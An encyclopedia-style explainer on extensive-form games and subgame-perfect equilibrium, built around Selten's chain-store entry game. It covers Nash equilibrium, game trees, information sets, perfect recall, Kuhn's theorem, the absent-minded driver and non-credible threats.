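# Extensive-form games and subgame-perfect equilibrium

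## Players, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

An extensive-form game describes a strategic situation as a tree of moves. The tree records who moves when, what each player knows when moving, and what each possible ending is worth to every player. Subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the players' plans to be in equilibrium in every part of the tree that is a game in itself, even a part that play never reaches. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced this requirement in 1965. It rules out equilibria that rely on threats nobody would carry out. It builds on Nash equilibrium, an older and simpler idea that can be explained with just a table of payoffs.

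Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives the example of someone who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one is exposed to falling rocks from a cliff, and one has cobras on it. A traveller facing only these dangers takes the safe bridge. If an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, the safe bridge is no longer the obvious choice, because the pursuer will expect it. The traveller now has to predict where the pursuer will wait, knowing that the pursuer is trying to predict which bridge the traveller will take.

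### Games and payoffs

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) uses this definition for games in which each player has finitely many strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a choice for every situation in which the player might have to act. A table called the normal form can represent a two-player game. Each row is a strategy of one player, each column is a strategy of the other, and each cell contains two payoffs, the row player's first. The players cannot bind themselves by contract unless signing the contract is one of the strategies.

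Payoffs represent preferences, so a higher number means that the player likes that outcome better, for any reason, such as money, pride, or a dislike of cheating people. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does. But Osborne and Rubinstein point out that some people would feel guilty about exploiting a partner and would rather both cooperated. For them, the 7 should be a number below 6, and a player whose partner cooperates then has no reason to defect. So cooperation in a laboratory does not by itself refute the theory, since the experimenter may have recorded cash rewards rather than preferences. However,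 an analyst who may revise the payoffs after watching people play can make the theory fit almost any behaviour.

When no player faces any risk, only the order of each player's payoffs matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry replaces the payoffs 2, 1 and 0 in a game with 100, 99 and 1, and the game stays the same. Payoffs also can't be meaningfully compared between players, so a player who gets 5 is not necessarily better off than one who gets 1.

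A ranking of outcomes cannot settle a choice that involves risk. If a player can either have a middling outcome for sure or gamble between the best and the worst, the choice depends on how much better the best outcome is. The usual solution comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1947 that a player whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as though maximising the expected value of a numerical scale, called utility. The expected payoff of a gamble is then the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Adding a constant to all of a player's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the player's preferences among gambles unchanged, but widening one gap between utilities relative to the others changes the player's attitude to risk.

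### The entry game

The running example comes from Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox*, which uses the story as a convenient way to describe a game and warns against taking it as a model of a real situation. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town one potential competitor is thinking of opening a shop. We consider a single town for now. In the version retold in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986), the competitor can enter the market or use the capital for something else. If the competitor enters, the store either accommodates it peacefully or fights it with aggressive pricing.

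Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, lists Selten's payoffs. With the newcomer's payoff first, they make this table:

| | Store accommodates | Store fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer enters** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Newcomer stays out** | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |

The newcomer likes peaceful entry best, then staying out, then a price war. The store likes keeping its monopoly best, then peaceful entry, then a price war. The two cells in the bottom row are identical because the store's plan makes no difference when the newcomer stays out.

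### Best responses and equilibria

A strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies if no other strategy would give the player a higher payoff against them. If *u* is the player's payoff function, *s* is the player's own strategy and *t* is the strategies of everyone else, then *s* is a best response to *t* when *u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*x*, *t*) for every strategy *x* available to the player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, though two players might both gain by changing together, as they would in the prisoner's dilemma.

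One can find the equilibria of the entry game by going through the cells:

- (Enter, accommodate) is an equilibrium. The newcomer would drop from 2 to 1 by staying out, and the store would drop from 2 to 0 by fighting.
- (Enter, fight) is not. The newcomer would rather stay out and get 1, and the store would rather accommodate and get 2.
- (Stay out, accommodate) is not. The newcomer could enter and get 2 instead of 1.
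- (Stay out, fight) is an equilibrium. The newcomer would drop from 1 to 0 by entering, and the store gets 5 whatever it plans.

The last case depends on the "or equal" in the definition. If the newcomer stays out, fighting and accommodating give the same payoff, so fighting is still a best response.

These are the pure equilibria, in which each player chooses one strategy with certainty. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several strategies. If the store fights with probability *q*, a newcomer who enters gets 2 with probability 1 − *q* and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff from entering is 2(1 − *q*). Staying out gives 1 for sure, so it is a best response whenever 2(1 − *q*) ≤ 1, which means *q* ≥ 1/2. If the newcomer stays out, the store gets 5 whatever the value of *q*. Staying out therefore forms a Nash equilibrium with any *q* from 1/2 to 1, and (stay out, fight) is the case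 where *q* = 1.

There are no other Nash equilibria. Suppose the newcomer enters with positive probability *p*. The store then expects 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from accommodating and only 5(1 − *p*) from fighting, so it must accommodate for certain. The newcomer's only best response is then to enter for certain, which gives (enter, accommodate).

The threshold of one half depends on the sizes of the payoffs, while the two pure equilibria depend only on their ranking. If peaceful entry were worth 3 to the newcomer, the ranking and the pure equilibria would stay the same, but the store would have to fight with probability at least two thirds to keep the newcomer out. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) adopt a reading in which each player picks a definite action rather than randomizing, and the probabilities describe what the other player believes about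 that action. On that reading, the family covers every case in which the newcomer stays out because it thinks a price war is at least as likely as peace.

Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the result, the loser would have done better to show the other side. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability one half. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed. The proof uses a rule for adjusting any set of mixed strategies. For each player, the rule calculates how much each pure strategy would earn above the player's current expected payoff, counting a shortfall as zero. It then adds these gains to the current probabilities and rescales them so they sum to 1. The rule is continuous, so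 by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. All the gains in that set must be zero, because if a player had a positive gain, the rescaling would lower the probability of the least profitable strategy in that player's mix, which has no gain. Since no pure strategy offers a gain, the players are in equilibrium.

The theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. The entry game has more than one, and the newcomer prefers (enter, accommodate) while the store prefers any equilibrium in which the newcomer stays out.

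### What the players know

The definition does not specify how players arrive at an equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein treat an equilibrium as a stable convention, in which everyone knows how people behave in the situation and nobody who thinks it over finds a reason to behave differently. Aumann and Brandenburger asked instead what players would have to know for their choices to form an equilibrium. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, the players' choices must form a Nash equilibrium, almost by definition, though the last of these conditions is the demanding one.

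That demand often fails in practice. In the traveler's dilemma, two people each name a whole number of dollars from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one also pays 5 dollars to the other. If both name the same number above 180, either can gain 4 dollars by going one lower, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 180. Osborne and Rubinstein report that, of 21,000 students of game theory, 22 per cent chose 180 and 43 per cent chose 300. The most profitable answer against these students was 298. An equilibrium strategy can therefore be a poor choice against people who do not play the equilibrium.

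Arguments about sequential games often assume common knowledge, which is stronger than knowledge of this simple kind. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) entry describes a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but may think that nobody else does. Once a student says so aloud, the fact is common knowledge. This can change what people do. Suppose two diners both have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which both already know, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy have wiped their faces. At the first ring neither moves. At the second both wipe their faces, because each realises that the other would have wiped at the first ring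 after seeing a clean face. Neither could have concluded this without the announcement.

A game has complete information when its rules and everyone's payoffs are common knowledge. In the entry game, the newcomer knows that the store gets 2 from accommodating and 0 from fighting, the store knows that the newcomer knows this, and so on. Rosenthal doubted that any real situation fully meets this condition but thought that some come close enough for the model to be reasonable. Nash equilibrium can arise without common knowledge of the game. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that if each of two players knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, the result also requires that the players' expectations be common knowledge and that any differences between their beliefs come from differences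 in what they have observed.

### From the table back to the tree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out game theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (Myerson, 1999) traces the theory's use of tables to a 1928 paper by von Neumann. Von Neumann argued that because a strategy covers every situation that might arise, a player loses nothing by choosing one before play begins, without seeing the others' choices. Any game, however long, then reduces to a single simultaneous choice of strategies. He also assumed that one side's gain is always another's loss and that larger groups of players form coalitions. Nash dropped both assumptions, first in a two-page note in 1950 and then at length in 1951. Harold Kuhn gave the game tree a new general formulation in work that culminated in 1953. In 1965 Selten showed that some of the equilibria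 in the table look irrational in the tree. Nash, Selten and John Harsanyi, who had extended the theory to games without complete information, shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics. Selten's 1965 article was about competition among a few firms, and according to Econlib he later wrote that he had not suspected people would cite it almost exclusively for its definition of subgame perfection.

The entry game illustrates Selten's complaint. Its table doesn't show who moves first or whether the players move simultaneously. Trockel notes that one can turn a two-by-two table into a tree in two ways, depending on which player goes first. In Selten's story, the newcomer decides first, and the store sees that decision before responding. This order casts doubt on (stay out, fight), because once the newcomer had entered, fighting would give the store 0 when it could have 2.

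## The game tree, information and strategies

Game theorists still use Kuhn's 1953 definition of a game tree. The tree shows the order of moves, which a payoff table leaves out. It can also include chance events, such as the deal of a hand of cards, and moves that some players cannot see.

### The parts of a tree

A game tree consists of points, called nodes, joined by branches. Play begins at the root node and follows one branch at a time until it reaches an end node, which has no branches leading onward. Each end node assigns a payoff to each player. Every other node belongs either to a player, who chooses the next branch, or to chance, with the probability of each branch given in the tree.

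The entry game has this tree, with the newcomer's payoff first:

```
Newcomer
 ├── stays out ──────────────── 1, 5
 └── enters ── Store
                ├── accommodates ── 2, 2
                └── fights ──────── 0, 0
```

The tree has three endings, while the table has four cells, two of them for staying out.

Only one route leads from the root to any given node, so each node corresponds to a complete record of the moves before it. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, uses these records, called histories, to define a game. A game without chance or hidden moves has four ingredients: the players, the histories that end the game, a function that assigns a player to every unfinished history, and each player's preferences over the endings. In the entry game, the function assigns the newcomer to the empty history, when nothing has happened yet, and the store to the history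 (enter). The histories also determine the available actions, since after a history *h* the player can choose any action *a* for which (*h*, *a*) is also a history. Osborne's only restriction is that a history that ends the game cannot be the beginning of a longer one. Histories may be infinitely long, so the definition also covers games with no last move.

### Moves that a player cannot see

To allow for hidden moves, Kuhn grouped each player's nodes into information sets. A player knows which information set play has reached, but not which node within it. All the nodes in a set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the player could tell the nodes apart by looking at the options (Hillas and Kohlberg 1996, *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*).

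Information sets allow a tree to represent simultaneous moves. In matching pennies, the tree has to put one player first, and that player chooses heads or tails. The second player then has two nodes, one after each choice, and both belong to one information set. The second player cannot tell the nodes apart, so they must choose the same side at both. Either player can go first in the tree, since neither choice can depend on the other. If the second player could see the first coin, each node would be its own information set, and the second player could win every time.

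Information can also be partial. Suppose one player chooses left, centre or right, and the other can see whether the choice was left but cannot tell centre from right. The second player then has one information set with a single node and another with two. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) uses this example in a study of language models that turn verbal descriptions of games into trees. The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, had particular trouble with hidden moves. They did much better when they identified the information sets before building the full tree. With that extra stage and a routine for correcting errors in the code, the best model correctly converted all 18 games in one test set.

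### Perfect information, complete information and perfect recall

A game has perfect information when every information set contains a single node, so whoever moves knows all the earlier moves. Chess and the entry game have perfect information, but matching pennies does not, even though both players know the payoffs and neither forgets anything.

A game has complete information when its rules and payoffs are common knowledge among the players. Suppose the newcomer does not know whether the store's owner dreads a price war or would enjoy one. The newcomer and the store still see and remember each other's moves, but the newcomer does not know the store's payoffs. Harsanyi represented this uncertainty by adding a chance move at the start of the tree that decides what kind of owner the store has. Only the store sees the result. If the probabilities and the rest of the larger tree are common knowledge,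 the new game has complete information. It still lacks perfect information, because the newcomer cannot see the result of the chance move.

Perfect recall means that no player forgets anything they once knew or did. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define it through a player's experience at a node, which is the list of the player's information sets on the path to that node and the actions the player took there. A player has perfect recall if, within each of their information sets, the experience is the same at every node. A man who locks his front door and later cannot remember whether he did so lacks perfect recall, even if he knows all the payoffs and nobody else has moved. He also lacks perfect information, although the only move hidden from him is his own. A player who forgets something cannot tell at least two nodes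 apart, so every game with perfect information also has perfect recall.

### Strategies as complete plans

A pure strategy names one action at each of the player's information sets. A player's number of pure strategies is therefore the product of the numbers of actions at those sets. In the entry game, the store has one information set with two actions, so it has two pure strategies.

Now let the store face newcomers in two towns in turn, with everyone seeing what happened in the first town before the second newcomer decides. The store may have to respond to entry at four points:

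- in the first town;
- in the second town, after the first newcomer stayed out;
- in the second town, after the store accommodated the first newcomer;
- in the second town, after the store fought the first newcomer.

The store has two actions at each of its four decision points, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 pure strategies. The first newcomer has two strategies and the second has eight, because the second chooses an action for each of the three possible outcomes in the first town. The tree has nine endings, but the full table has 2 × 8 × 16 = 256 cells. The gap grows quickly because each additional town triples the number of possible histories. In Selten's version with twenty towns, the store has (3²⁰ − 1)/2 decision points, or about 1.7 billion, and its number of pure strategies is 2 raised to that power.

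Each of the sixteen plans includes an instruction that the store will never use if it follows the plan. For instance, a store that plans to fight in the first town must still specify what it would do in the second town if it had accommodated in the first. Osborne admits that "strategy" is a misleading word for a plan that includes such instructions. These instructions don't affect how the game ends, and so don't affect which plans form a Nash equilibrium, but they matter because other players may need to think about them.

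Osborne's example has two players, and the first may move twice:

```
Player 1
 ├── D ─────────────── 2, 0
 └── C ── Player 2
           ├── F ────────── 3, 1
           └── E ── Player 1
                     ├── G ── 1, 2
                     └── H ── 0, 0
```

Player 1 has four strategies: CG, CH, DG and DH. Choosing D ends the game at once. Whether D is wise depends on what Player 2 would do after C, which depends on what Player 2 expects from Player 1's second move. If Player 2 expects G, E is worth 2 to Player 2 and F only 1, so Player 2 would choose E. C would then give Player 1 only 1, and D is better. If Player 2 expects H, E is worth 0 to Player 2, so Player 2 would choose F and C would give Player 1 a payoff of 3. Justifying D therefore requires an assumption about a move that Player 1 will never make after choosing D.

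In one of Osborne's two interpretations, the unused part of a strategy is what the player would do after a mistake, so DG means "I intend to choose D, but if I choose C by accident, I will then choose G." This fits a setting where people play the game many times and occasionally slip or experiment, so that everyone eventually learns how the others behave even at points the game seldom reaches.

It may instead describe what the players expect of one another. On this reading, DG means that Player 1 chooses D and believes that, after C, Player 2 would expect G. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, defends a similar view, in which a strategy combines a plan of action with the considerations that make the plan a good one. Rubinstein argues that game theorists cause confusion by usually defining a strategy as a plan but not using the concept that way. Under this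 interpretation, however, a player cannot choose a whole strategy, because part of it consists of other people's expectations. Osborne also notes that the interpretation fails when a player has two equally good actions at some point, because the others cannot work out from the player's preferences which one to expect.

### Randomising once or at every move

A player can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the store draws one of its sixteen plans before play begins. With a behaviour strategy, it randomises separately at each information set when play reaches it. Behaviour strategies are easier to write down. In the two-town game, a mixed strategy requires fifteen probabilities (the sixteenth follows, because they sum to 1), while a behaviour strategy requires four. Behaviour strategies also seem less flexible, because the draws are independent, so the choice at one information set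 cannot depend on the draw at another.

Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by using behaviour strategies. For each of that player's mixed strategies, there is a behaviour strategy that gives every ending the same probability as the mixed strategy does, whatever the other players do.

Suppose the store tosses a coin before play, then fights every newcomer if it lands heads and accommodates every newcomer if it lands tails. At each decision point, the matching behaviour strategy gives each action the probability that the store's plan prescribes it, given that the plan allows play to reach that point. In the first town, both plans are still possible, so the store fights with probability 1/2. The same is true in the second town if the first newcomer stayed out. If the first newcomer entered, the store's response shows which way the coin landed, so the store is certain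 to respond the same way in the second town.

If both newcomers enter, the mixed and behaviour strategies both give two fights with probability 1/2 and two peaceful entries with probability 1/2. Under the mixed strategy, a store that would fight in the first town would also fight in the second if the first newcomer stayed out, whereas under the behaviour strategy those choices are independent. This difference cannot affect the outcome because the first newcomer cannot both enter and stay out, so no single play includes both choices.

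The general proof works in the same way. At each information set, the behaviour strategy gives each action its probability among the plans that allow play to reach that set. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the total probability of the plans that follow that path. Hillas and Kohlberg explain that perfect recall makes this possible. If two choices lie on the same path, the player remembers the earlier one when making the later one, so a behaviour strategy can make the later choice depend on the earlier one.

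Kuhn's theorem and Nash's theorem together imply that every finite tree with perfect recall has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Hillas and Kohlberg note that some proofs of Nash's theorem would fail if applied directly to behaviour strategies, because they assume that an average of two best responses is also a best response. Suppose a single player can stop and get 1, or go on and then choose between 1 and 0. One optimal plan is to stop, but to pick 0 if the player does go on. Another is to go on and pick 1. A player who averages the two plans at each decision point goes on half the time and then picks 0 half the time, for an expected payoff of only 3/4.

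Kuhn's theorem can fail when a player forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an old interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the forgetful player is an organisation whose members share interests but cannot always communicate. Suppose the manager of the store's second branch never learns what happened in the first town. Head office can still toss one coin and send both managers the same instruction. If both newcomers enter, the store then fights twice or not at all. Managers who randomise separately cannot reproduce this. If each tosses a coin, for example, the store fights in exactly one town half the time.

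### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also let a behaviour strategy achieve something that no mixed strategy can. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver sits in a bar and plans the trip home. The second exit from the highway leads home, worth 4. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and on reaching one the driver will not remember whether there was another before it. Both exits therefore belong to one information set, even though one comes after the other on the same path.

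The driver has two pure strategies. Always exiting gives 0, and always driving on gives 1. A mixed strategy draws one of these in the bar, so its expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1 and cannot exceed 1. A behaviour strategy randomises afresh at each intersection. If the driver goes on with probability *p* each time, the probability of getting home is *p*(1 − *p*) and the probability of ending up at the motel is *p*². The expected payoff is

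4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A fair coin gives 1.25. Randomising separately at each intersection helps because the driver needs to act differently at the two, and a plan chosen at random in the bar gives the same instruction at both. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, for a lone decision maker, randomising can beat the best pure strategy only with this kind of forgetting, which they call absent-mindedness.

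They also thought the example was a paradox. Suppose the driver cannot randomise and has planned to drive on. On reaching an intersection, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then has an expected payoff of 2, while the plan gives only 1. The driver now wants to change the plan, although everything that has happened was certain in advance. The problem remains if the driver can randomise. A driver who goes on with probability 2/3 always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the probability of being at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If the driver could now choose a new *p* for the rest of the trip, the best choice would be 1/3.

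Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no inconsistency, because a driver at an intersection can decide only what to do there. Suppose the driver expects to go on with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. Exiting now gives 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, which averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Going on gives an expected 2 at the first and 1 at the second, which averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the averages are equal, the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein's paper reaches a similar result by treating the driver at each intersection as a separate decision maker.

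In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa objects to the model itself, arguing that decisions can and should be described so that no path passes through the same information set twice. Kuhn's original definition already included this restriction. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answer the replies in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, explaining that they had aimed to expose serious problems in the usual model of imperfect recall. The dispute concerns how the driver should reason on the road and does not affect the gap between 1 and 4/3. Most work in game theory avoids these difficulties by assuming perfect recall.

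### From the tree to a table

A game tree can be turned into a table with one entry for each combination of the players' pure strategies. Each entry gives the payoffs at the ending that the combination leads to from the root. If there are chance moves, a combination may lead to several endings, and the entry gives the expected payoffs. The Nash equilibria of the tree are the Nash equilibria of this table.

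Different trees can give the same table. Suppose the store has to set its prices before it learns whether the newcomer has opened a shop. In the new tree, the store has a node after each of the newcomer's choices, and both nodes belong to one information set. The store still has two strategies, low prices or normal ones, and if its prices do not affect anyone's payoffs when the newcomer stays out, the table is unchanged. However, a store that planned to fight can no longer reconsider after seeing the newcomer enter, as it could in the original tree.

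Many tables also contain duplicate strategies. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, use a tree in which Player 1 stops or continues, then Player 2 does the same, and then Player 1 chooses again. Player 1 has four strategies, but the two that stop at once lead to the same ending, whatever they specify for the last move. Merging such duplicates gives the reduced normal form, which here has three rows instead of four. In the two-town game, merging reduces the store's sixteen strategies to eight, because strategies that differ only in an instruction the store will never use become one.

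### Does the table leave out anything that matters?

Von Neumann thought that rational players need only the table. Quesada (2001), in *The normal form is not sufficient*, describes this as the traditionally dominant view and argues against it. Defenders of the view can point out that many trees differ only in presentation. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger cite work that F. B. Thompson began in 1952, which identified a small set of ways to redraw a tree without changing the strategic problem. These steps can turn one tree into another exactly when the two have the same reduced table. Yet some redrawings change which equilibria are subgame-perfect, which looks like a defect if the players face the same problem either way.

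In the entry game, fighting is never better for the store than accommodating, and it is worse if the newcomer enters. Game theorists call such a strategy dominated. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss the principle that rational players avoid dominated strategies. This principle is enough to reject (stay out, fight) using only the table.

It does not always work. Hillas and Kohlberg give a game in which Player 1 can choose T, which ends the game with payoffs of 5 and 4, or B, after which the two players move simultaneously:

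| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| **B, then U** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| **B, then D** | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

No strategy is dominated. In one equilibrium, Player 1 chooses T because Player 2 plans to choose L or C with equal probability, which would give Player 1 at most 4 after B. But the part of the game after B is itself a game, and each of its equilibria gives Player 1 at least 6. A Player 1 who expects equilibrium play after B should therefore choose B. This argument is obvious from the tree but can't be found by looking for dominated strategies.

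A stricter test on the table does catch it. In 1978 Roger Myerson defined proper equilibrium, in which players may make mistakes, but mistakes that reduce their payoff more are much rarer. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger cite a 1984 result by Eric van Damme that any proper equilibrium of a table corresponds to sensible play in every tree with that table, including at points off the equilibrium path. So one can always find an equilibrium from the table alone that is also sensible in the tree.

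In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993) showed that information sets and subgames, the parts of a tree that are games in themselves, leave recognisable patterns in the reduced table. In the entry game, for example, the store's payoffs are the same across the bottom row, which suggests that its decision matters only after entry. An analyst can therefore reason as though the store decides after entry, even without seeing the tree.

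Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger found a limit to this approach. Payoffs may be equal because of the tree's structure or because two different endings happen to have the same payoffs. To rule out such coincidences, they filled the table with endings instead of payoffs. In their three-move example, Player 2 has two strategies and the reduced table leaves Player 1 with three, so a tree that produced this table directly could have only one decision node for each player. If Player 1 moved first, two of the three rows would each have the same ending in both columns, but only one row does. If Player 2 moved first, one column would have the same ending throughout, but neither does. No tree therefore has this reduced table as its full table, and rebuilding the original tree requires knowing which strategies were merged.

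There is also evidence that people respond to features of the tree that the table omits. Hammond (2007) discusses the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If one chooses first and the other cannot see the choice, the table is the same as when they choose simultaneously. Hammond notes that players' behaviour in experiments nevertheless seems to contradict von Neumann's view, and suggests that the players may tacitly understand what the first mover would have announced if they could talk. This suggests that the order of moves can help people choose between equilibria even when the second player cannot see the first move. It does not prove that rational players need the tree, since meeting at either event is an equilibrium in both versions.

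*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) defines solutions as sets of Nash equilibria of the game's table, but its first axiom requires every solution to be consistent with backward induction, which means reasoning from the last moves in the tree to the first.

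## Non-credible threats and the definition of subgame perfection

Suppose the newcomer and the store agree beforehand on (stay out, fight), meaning that the newcomer will not open a shop and the store will start a price war if the newcomer opens one anyway. This is a Nash equilibrium, so neither side gains by breaking the agreement as long as the other keeps it. But the newcomer has good reason to doubt that the store would keep it, because once the shop is open, a price war gives the store 0 and peace gives it 2.

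Nash equilibrium allows the store's plan to fight because it compares payoffs calculated before play begins, so a bad choice at a point that play never reaches does not count against a plan. If the newcomer enters with probability *p*, the store's expected payoff from planning to fight is 2*p* lower than from planning to accommodate. The difference is 0.2 if *p* is 1/10 and zero if the newcomer never enters.

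The equilibrium path is the part of the tree that play reaches with positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies. In (stay out, fight), it runs from the newcomer's decision directly to the ending with payoffs 1 and 5. Slantchev (2008), in *Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, points out that an equilibrium can include bad choices only off this path. A bad choice at a decision point that play might reach would lower the player's expected payoff, so the player would gain by changing it. Choices off the path still affect the path, because the newcomer stays out only to avoid the fight it expects if it enters.

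A non-credible threat is a planned response that would hurt the player making it if they carried it out. The harm to the other side does not make it any more credible. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) illustrates this with nuisance suits, which plaintiffs bring only in the hope of a settlement. Suppose a trial would cost the plaintiff 10 and the defendant 100, and the plaintiff could expect to win 6 on average. The defendant would lose 106 on average at trial, so they would seem better off settling for 50. But the plaintiff would lose 4 by going to trial and would therefore drop the case if the defendant refused to pay. A defendant who realises this pays nothing, so a plaintiff who expects the refusal does not spend money on filing the suit.

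### Subgames

Selten's remedy was to apply the Nash condition separately to every part of the tree that is a game in itself. Such a part is a subgame, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. It starts at a decision node that is alone in its information set, so the player who moves there knows exactly what has happened.
2. It contains everything that can follow that node.
3. It does not divide an information set. If it contains one node from a set, it contains all of them.

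The part of the entry game that follows entry meets all three:

```
Store
 ├── accommodates ── 2, 2
 └── fights ──────── 0, 0
```

The part of the entry game that begins after the newcomer enters is a subgame, because the store knows that the newcomer has entered, both of the store's options are included, and no information set extends outside this part. The whole game also counts as a subgame, so the entry game has two. In a game with perfect information, every decision node starts a subgame, so the two-town game has eight. Matching pennies has only one, the game itself.

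Now suppose the newcomer chooses a site on the high street or on a side street and then asks a bank for a loan. The bank knows which site the newcomer chose. The store learns only whether the bank made the loan, and then decides whether to fight.

```
Newcomer
 ├── high street ── Bank
 │                   ├── refuses ── game ends
 │                   └── lends ──── Store fights or accommodates
 └── side street ── Bank
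                     ├── refuses ── game ends
                     └── lends ──── Store fights or accommodates
```

The only subgame in this tree is the whole game. The part that starts with the bank's decision about a high-street shop is not a subgame, even though the bank knows where it is in the tree and the part contains everything that can follow, because it includes only one of the two nodes that the store cannot tell apart. Anyone who played this part as a separate game would know that the shop was on the high street, which the store does not know. The store's best response may depend on how likely each site is, and that depends on a choice the newcomer made outside this part.

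Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, gives a similar reason for starting a subgame at a node that is alone in its information set. We can judge whether a player's plan is best from some point onward only if the player's expected payoff from that point is well defined. If the player might be at either of two nodes, that payoff is undefined without a belief about which node has been reached.

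### The definition

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, Selten (1994) defined it through the strategies that the full set induces on a subgame. These are each player's instructions for decisions inside the subgame, and they must be best responses to one another.

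With perfect information, the definition reduces to a single inequality. Let *s* be a set of strategies, and let *u*ₕ(*s*) be the expected payoff, starting from node *h*, of the player who moves at *h*. Then *s* is subgame-perfect if, at every decision node *h*,

*u*ₕ(*s*) ≥ *u*ₕ(*s*′)

for every *s*′ that differs from *s* only in that player's own strategy. Nash equilibrium makes the same comparison for each player, but only with payoffs calculated from the root.

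In the subgame after entry, only the store moves. If it fights with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 2(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0, so it must accommodate for certain. The newcomer then gets 2 from entering and 1 from staying out, so it must enter. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore (enter, accommodate). The equilibria in which the newcomer stays out are not subgame perfect, because they all require the store to fight with a probability of at least one half.

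This calculation started with the last decision and worked back, a procedure called backward induction. According to van Damme, every finite game has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium, despite the stricter definition.

The definition applies to strategies and not just to outcomes. In one of Rasmusen's examples, Smith chooses a large or small disk format, and Jones sees the choice and then chooses too. Both want their formats to match, and both like matching on large best. There are three pure Nash equilibria:

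| Jones's plan | Smith's choice | Result | Subgame-perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, whatever Smith does | Small | Both small | No |
| Large, whatever Smith does | Large | Both large | No |
| Copy Smith | Large | Both large | Yes |

If Jones always chooses small, the players end up with mismatched formats when Smith chooses large, and the same problem arises if Jones always chooses large and Smith chooses small. Jones's plan to always choose large leads to the best result for both players, but it is not subgame perfect, because Jones would not want to follow it in the subgame after Smith chooses small.

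### Indifference

A player may be indifferent between carrying out a threat and not. Suppose the store gets 2 after entry whether it fights or accommodates. Any *q* is then a best response in the subgame. The newcomer can stay out because it expects a fight, or enter because it expects the store to accommodate, and both equilibria are subgame-perfect. Subgame perfection rules out none of the Nash equilibria in this version of the game.

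If peace is worth 2.01 to the store instead, the threat is no longer credible and the newcomer enters in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Because a difference of one hundredth changes the prediction, an analyst who knows the payoffs only roughly should not rely heavily on it.

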